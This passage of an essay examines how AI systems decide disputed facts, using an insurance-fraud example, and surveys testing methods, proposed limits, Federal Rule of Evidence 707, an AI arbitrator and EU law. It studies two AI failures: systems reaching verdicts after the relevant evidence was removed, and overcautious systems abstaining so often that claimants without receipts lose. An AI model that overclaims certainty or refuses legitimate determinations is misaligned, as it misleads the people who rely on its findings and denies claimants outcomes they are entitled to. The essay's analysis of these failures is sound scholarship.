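Pavlíček and colleagues ran a similar test in their main study of 300 claims. They removed the relevant evidence and left only passages that fact-checkers had written about other claims. The systems should usually have declined to decide, but they reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of claims. Some of those verdicts may have come from training data about real events, which can't happen with an invented burglary. Most models in *Commit or Abstain?* also chose a legal authority when the right one was missing.

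The removal test also allows a strict consistency check. Her descriptions either match or differ, so without them the system's probability of fraud must lie between the probabilities it would give in those two cases, assuming the missing pages aren't themselves a sign of fraud. Suppose a system gives 40% without the descriptions, 80% if they differ, and 60% if they match, because matching descriptions sound rehearsed. These three answers can't all be right, since the descriptions would raise the probability of fraud whatever she said.

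A tester can also calculate how much weight the system gives the evidence. Adding the differing descriptions raises System B's probability from 40% to 80%. The odds rise sixfold, from 2:3 to 4:1, so System B is giving the descriptions a likelihood ratio of 6.

Researchers could check the ratio of 6 without knowing anything about the woman's bracelet. They could ask volunteers to describe a piece of jewelry on three occasions, with half describing something they own and half something they made up. If 60% of the liars and 30% of the honest volunteers changed their descriptions, the ratio would be only 2. A changed description should then raise the probability that the woman is lying from 40% to 57%, not 80%. Volunteers with no money at stake may lie differently from people committing fraud, but the experiment would at least show whether a ratio of 6 was plausible.

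### Consistent and wrong

The main objection to all these tests is that a system can pass them and still be wrong. Two systems might both treat the changing descriptions as doubling the odds of fraud, but one starts from a base rate of 5% and reaches about 10%, while the other starts from 40% and reaches 57%. Both could ignore the order of the pages, respond properly when the evidence is removed and obey the rules of probability. Yet under the preponderance standard, the insurer would pay based on the first system's estimate and refuse based on the second's. Deciding which to trust would require information about how common fraud is.

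A system could also respond reliably to bad evidence. If the insurer's staff have long believed that nervous people are lying, a system trained on their decisions may count a nervous phone call against every claimant. Removing the call would change the answer, so the system would seem to be using evidence about this claim. The removal test shows which evidence a finding depends on, but someone still has to establish whether that evidence separates liars from honest people.

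A system that called every claim fraudulent would never contradict itself when a tester reworded or reordered the file, but it would fail the removal test. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that finding no mistakes doesn't mean there are none. When they deliberately searched for positions that would confuse a chess program, they found up to nine times as many failures as with random positions.

An inconsistent system can still be very good. The same chess program, Leela Chess Zero, plays far better than any human, yet rotating or mirroring the board sometimes changed its estimate of a player's chance of winning by as much as 69%, in positions where this should have made no difference. An insurer therefore can't assume that the more consistent of two systems is more accurate.

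But passing the removal test does show what a particular finding depended on. If System B's answer falls from 80% to 40% without the woman's descriptions, the insurer knows that they made the difference and that her postcode and earlier claims weren't enough on their own. It can then ask her about the descriptions, which gives her a real chance to change the result. She might explain that each form had a different question: the first was about the bracelet's appearance, the second about its material, and the third about its value.

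## What rules should bind an AI fact-finder, and which exist?

Nothing so far requires the insurer to run such a test, or to ask the woman about her descriptions. A rule could, but rules that restrict AI systems can also do harm. Suppose the insurer's employees wrongly accuse 3% of honest claimants, while its AI system would accuse only 1%. With 98,000 honest claimants a year, banning the system would lead to 1,960 extra false accusations a year. If the percentages were reversed, allowing the system would add the same number. The insurer can't tell which is true, because so few of its claims get a confirmed answer, so it should prefer limits that would help in either case. Six possible limits come from the theory of proof, and some meet that standard better than others.

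### No adverse finding on profile data alone

Under this limit, nobody could lose a dispute without some evidence about the event itself. Being honest does not protect the woman from a profile score, and the score's mistakes tend to affect the same people repeatedly.

The limit does the most harm when the profile is accurate and there is no other evidence. If 200 claims each had a 90% probability of fraud on the profile alone, the insurer would have to pay all of them, including about 180 fraudulent ones. At $3,000 a claim, the fraud would cost $540,000, which honest policyholders would pay through their premiums. Krauss's complaint about discounting good evidence applies here, because the limit protects about 20 honest claimants at other policyholders' expense.

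His complaint assumes somebody has confirmed the 90%. If the figure comes from the insurer's old files, it may only measure how often employees distrusted people with that profile. The insurer could still use the score to decide which claims to investigate.

Enforcement is harder because a language model that reads the whole file can work out the woman's neighborhood from the name of the police station, even if her postcode has been deleted. The insurer would still need to run the removal test.

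### The strength of the evidence or a verdict?

An AI system could report how strong each piece of evidence is and leave the conclusion to a person. The conclusion also depends on the base rate, which may be unknown, and on how bad each kind of mistake is, which is a policy question. A software developer has no special authority to settle either.

Suppose the system reports that the woman's changing descriptions are six times as probable if she is lying. The probability that she is lying then depends on how common fraud was among such claims to begin with:

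| Base rate of fraud | Probability of fraud given the descriptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6% |
| 5% | 24% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 40% | 80% |

A system that reported only "80%" would not show that it had chosen the last row of the table. But a likelihood ratio is easy to misread. An employee who took "six times" to mean odds of six to one would put the probability at 86% whatever the base rate. Showing employees the whole table should make that mistake less common.

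The employee still has to choose a row of the table, and might choose worse than the software would. If the insurer has audited a random sample of claims, it has a reasonable estimate of the base rate and should build it into the system. Without an audit, anyone's choice is a guess, but an employee who sees the table at least knows that the guess decides the case.

### A duty to abstain

If the reasonable guesses fall on both sides of the threshold, the system should decline to answer and report that the evidence doesn't settle the question. The burden of proof would then determine who loses, as it does in court.

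When a fact-finder abstains, the party with the burden of proof loses, and which party that is depends on the question. In an ordinary insurance dispute, the policyholder has to prove the loss and the insurer has to prove fraud. If nobody can tell whether the woman lied or whether the bracelet was in the drawer, the insurer can't treat her as a fraud, but it doesn't have to pay her for the bracelet either. Both results can be right on the same evidence, but the insurer should then record "loss not proved" in her file instead of "fraud." The wording matters to her when she next applies for insurance, and to anyone who later trains a system on the file.

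A system can avoid every wrongful finding by always abstaining, but then it would be useless. An overly cautious system would also probably abstain more often on claims from people without receipts, who would then lose whenever they had the burden of proof. If the hard cases go to employees who guess with more confidence, the claimants gain nothing. Testers can check for too much caution without knowing the truth about disputed claims. They could write files with overwhelming evidence, such as a confession and a matching sales record, and count how often the system still abstained. They could check for too little caution by removing the decisive evidence, as in the previous tests.

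### Reasons tied to items in the file

When the system does make a finding, each reason it gives should refer to a document or statement in the file. Di Bello's argument for specificity supports this rule, because it requires an accusation to address the particular burglary in some detail. The woman can answer a letter that quotes her forms, but "Claims like yours are often fraudulent" gives her nothing to correct. The cited items must also be the ones that affected the finding, which the removal test can check.

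Some good findings depend on many weak clues, as in Ross's example of the bus with the unusual tires and hubcap. Ten independent clues with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would multiply the odds by about 58, but removing any one of them would hardly change the answer, so testers would need to remove clues in groups. A short letter might have to leave out most of the clues.

A more accurate system might also be unable to provide any reasons for its findings. Refusing to use it would spare people misleading letters but expose more of them to false accusations. That would be a bad choice if someone had measured the system's accuracy on similar cases. If nobody has, the insurer gives up no known accuracy by requiring reasons, and the claimant gets reasons she can check.

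### A real chance to contest

She has to receive those reasons before the decision takes effect. Adams argues that a court's method should protect people who are in fact innocent, and the accused often has evidence that nobody else has. The woman might know of a photograph from a cousin's wedding that shows her wearing the bracelet.

Michigan's MiDAS software treated a failure to reply as fraud, which shows that a right to reply can mean little in practice. People have a real chance to reply only if the notice reaches them and they have enough time to answer it, and silence alone should never count as proof.

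Replies take time to read, and dishonest claimants can learn from detailed reasons what to rehearse. An insurer can reduce the second problem by disclosing the evidence but not how much weight its software gives each item. A harder problem is that a right to reply mostly helps people who argue well. AI judges tend to favor the more skillful advocate, and the woman with the missing bracelet gave up after one angry letter. The insurer could partly make up for this by requiring someone to list the innocent explanations for the evidence before any finding of fraud, whether or not the claimant replies.

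### A human who decides

The last limit is the most popular and the hardest to evaluate. A person can take responsibility for a finding, and other people can question or dismiss that person. The Australian judge who demanded "actual persuasion" also assumed there was somebody to persuade. But a reviewer protects the woman only by correcting bad drafts, and the evidence on whether reviewers do so is mixed.

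Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggestion supposedly from an AI system, though the researchers had chosen it. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%.

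Workers at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania were less easily misled when a software fault gave some of them incorrect risk scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They had other information about the family, including what the caller had told them. An insurance employee who reads only the AI system's summary of a file has nothing to check it against.

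*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

Careful review could make an AI system's findings less accurate. Suppose the system is wrong about 5 claims in 100. A reviewer corrects 3 of those mistakes but also overturns 4 of the 95 correct findings, leaving 6 mistakes instead of 5. Review improves accuracy only when the reviewer corrects more findings than they wrongly overturn, and nobody can count either without confirmed answers.

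The number of drafts that reviewers change is therefore a poor measure of the reviewers' value. A reviewer who approves 99% of drafts may be careless, or the drafts may be good. A better test is to give two groups of reviewers the same closed file with drafts that reach opposite conclusions. If 80% find fraud after reading a draft that alleges it, and 30% do after reading a draft that clears the claimant, the draft alone has changed the result by 50 percentage points. The insurer could then test whether the gap shrinks when reviewers record their own view before reading the draft. This extra step would cost more because each reviewer would have to read the whole file.

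### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

The most closely studied American proposal deals with AI output as evidence for a human judge or jury, not with AI systems that decide. It builds on Rule 702, which governs expert witnesses in federal courts. A party who calls an expert must show that the testimony will more likely than not meet four requirements:

1. It will help the fact-finder.
2. It has a sufficient basis in facts or data.
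3. It uses reliable principles and methods.
4. It applies them reliably to the case.

An expert who relies on AI already has to meet this standard. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) explains that the committee of judges and lawyers he chairs worried about AI output presented without an expert. A technician who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program isn't giving an expert opinion, so a party might use the technician to get the program's answer into court without showing that the program is reliable. Rule 707 would apply the four requirements to such output when there is no expert witness.

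The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings on proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule because AI output often works like expert testimony, as its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* explains. The U.S. Department of Justice thought that Rule 702 already covered the problem and that the new rule addressed speculative future needs, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, saying that parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

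Most commenters thought the first draft's term, "machine-generated," covered too much. One witness wanted standards written for machines instead of those used for human experts (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet*, 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation feared that the rule would backfire by letting in more unreliable testimony, which could happen if parties took it as permission to replace an expert with machine output (*In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707*, 2026).

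The law firm Becker argued in *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026) that courts already admit human evidence with a substantial risk of error, including eyewitness identification, and let the other side challenge it. This is a serious point, since a court that excludes an AI system's evidence and hears a less reliable eyewitness instead is more likely to make a mistake. But a lawyer can ask an eyewitness how far away she was standing, while the technician who ran the software can't answer the equivalent questions about it.

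In May 2026 the committee revised the draft. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" and requires notice to the other side. An expert must ordinarily explain how the system produced its output, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The committee decided to consult technology experts in the fall instead of putting this version out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated at the time that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

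The committee met again in Boston on October 15, 2026, and began with a panel on deepfakes, which are convincing fabrications made with AI. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a lawyer from OpenAI told the panel she didn't believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images. If she is right, even the wedding photograph might not settle whether the bracelet existed. Under a second draft rule, 901(c), a party who called a photograph fake would first have to produce evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the photograph was more likely than not genuine.

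Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey reported that a party had challenged something as a deepfake. Brinsa notes that such a survey can't count fakes that nobody questioned. Neither draft is in force. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* was describing officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Ontario's Civil Rules Committee expected to have the text of rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes in November 2026, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026). The American law professor Jeffrey Bellin has written an article that would treat an AI system's statements as hearsay, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them outside court,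 and Bellin would also stop a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT had named the culprit. The usual exceptions to the rule would still let some AI evidence in.

Furman thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't fit AI statements, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That could equally be a reason to exclude the statements. But excluding a person's secondhand statement gives the party offering it a reason to bring that person to court, and there is nobody to bring when the statement came from software.

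### Showing reliability without an error rate

All these drafts leave a problem for disputes in which nobody learns the truth. Under the committee's draft note to Rule 707, a judge would ask whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances like those of the case. If nobody can explain how the system reaches its answers, the judge should usually exclude its answers unless an expert can describe its training and point to validation studies with a low error rate. A system that judges whether burglary claims are honest can't have an ordinary validation study, because most of the claims in the study would have no confirmed answer.

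A judge who applied the note strictly would exclude such a system's conclusion. But human experts' methods can also be untested. A fraud investigator with twenty years' experience may never have learned which of her suspicions were right, yet Rule 702 lets her testify if she can explain how her experience supports her opinion. Admitting her while excluding the software would treat two untested methods differently. She can at least answer questions, but the judge should ask about her error rate as well as the software's.

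A party could instead offer only the parts of the system's analysis that somebody can test. For example, researchers can measure how often software matches a pry mark to the wrong screwdriver, or how often honest people change their description of a bracelet. The fact-finder would hear those results and draw the conclusion. This is the second limit again, and a court could adopt it without a new rule.

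The person facing the evidence could also do some of the testing. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Rediet Abebe, Moritz Hardt and colleagues, 2022) proposes letting the defense search for inputs that are close to the facts of the case and make the software fail. Its example is software that analyzes mixed DNA samples, where an average error rate may be a poor guide to accuracy on one unusual sample. Laboratories can mix DNA from known people, so these tests have known answers even though the answer in the case itself is unknown.

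In the case of the missing bracelet, the woman's lawyer could write honest claims similar to hers and see whether the insurer's system flags any as fraudulent. A few errors would be strong evidence that the system might have misjudged her claim too. Finding no errors would be less informative, because even a perfect result on 300 such claims chosen at random would show only, with 95% confidence, that the error rate on claims of that kind was below about 1%. The result also wouldn't cover types of claim that nobody had thought to write.

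This kind of testing requires access to the software, and vendors often refuse it because they regard their code as a trade secret. The draft note would have judges consider whether the other party and independent evaluators had access. It also helps to have an expert to cross-examine. Lawyers for Civil Justice, an advocacy group, asks in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether anyone can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial without one.

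### An AI arbitrator in use

Rule 707 would not apply to private arbitration, where AI has gone further than in the courts. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched its AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that have two parties and need no live witnesses. It said that it had trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards. AAA's *AI Arbitrator* describes the procedure:

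1. Both parties agree to use the system and submit their arguments, evidence and legal sources.
2. The system summarizes the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties check or correct the summaries.
3. It prepares a longer account of the case, including a timeline and each side's position. The parties comment on this account for the arbitrator.
4. It summarizes the main issues for a human arbitrator to edit, then analyzes them. The arbitrator can give it feedback.
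5. It drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final award.

The parties' check in the second and third steps guards against misread documents. A contractor knows whether an invoice was for the roof or the foundations, so some of the system's mistakes can be checked against a known answer. But the parties never see the system's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so if the draft gives too much weight to one email, the losing party can't point this out before the award is final.

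Catching the draft's errors then depends on the arbitrator. If the system has learned flawed reasoning from past awards, an arbitrator who reasons the same way is unlikely to notice. AAA emphasizes that a human always decides, but publishing how often arbitrators changed the draft's result would be more informative. AAA could also give some arbitrators closed cases without a draft and compare their awards with those made with one.

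The association also offers a simulator, built on the same system, that lets lawyers see how an arbitrator might analyze their case before they file it. The quality of advocacy affects AI judges' decisions, so a party could in principle rewrite its argument until the simulated result improved. That would mostly help parties who could afford the extra work.

AAA reports savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time. It calls these early results and doesn't say how many cases they come from, so they are weak evidence of how the system performs in general use. The savings could still matter a great deal, because a subcontractor who is owed $20,000 may abandon the claim if arbitration costs $15,000, leaving the injustice uncorrected. Both sides also have to consent, which makes errors easier to justify than in a fraud system that people haven't agreed to.

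### European law on courts and benefit fraud

European law comes closer to regulating AI fact-finders directly. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, counts helping judges research facts or apply the law to them among high-risk uses, along with similar uses in arbitration when the outcome has legal effects. Developers of systems for these uses must document them, manage their risks and design them so that a person can oversee and override them. The Act's preamble adds that AI may support a judge's decision but must not replace it.

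The high-risk list also includes systems that authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. A system like MiDAS, which was used to demand repayment, would clearly qualify if it were used in Europe. It is less clear whether a system that only picked files for an investigator to examine would qualify.

Most duties for these high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses on this list. The proposal didn't change the Act's ban on using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime. That ban has applied since February 2025, with an exception for systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts about a crime. The ban is close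 to the first of the six limits, though it covers only crime prediction.

The woman with the missing bracelet would get little from the Act. Its high-risk list covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, but not fraud detection in home insurance. She would have to rely on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is when the decision is necessary for a contract, but even then the company must let her obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

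An insurer can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve." In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In 2025 the same court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. These rulings give some legal force to the limits on reasons, contesting and human review.

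Governments can make such decisions automatically only with a legal basis and safeguards for the people affected. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined official records to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. The judges held that the law behind it violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders couldn't check how the system worked. They ruled without finding out how many of its flags were wrong. Data protection authorities may not supervise judges acting in their judicial role, so someone who objects to a judge's use of AI would normally have to appeal.

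Neither European law nor the American drafts require a system to report the strength of the evidence instead of a conclusion, or to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. The AI Act does require high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and to come with a statement of their accuracy. The developer of a system that helps judges decide disputed facts will be tempted to report how often it agrees with past judgments as its accuracy.
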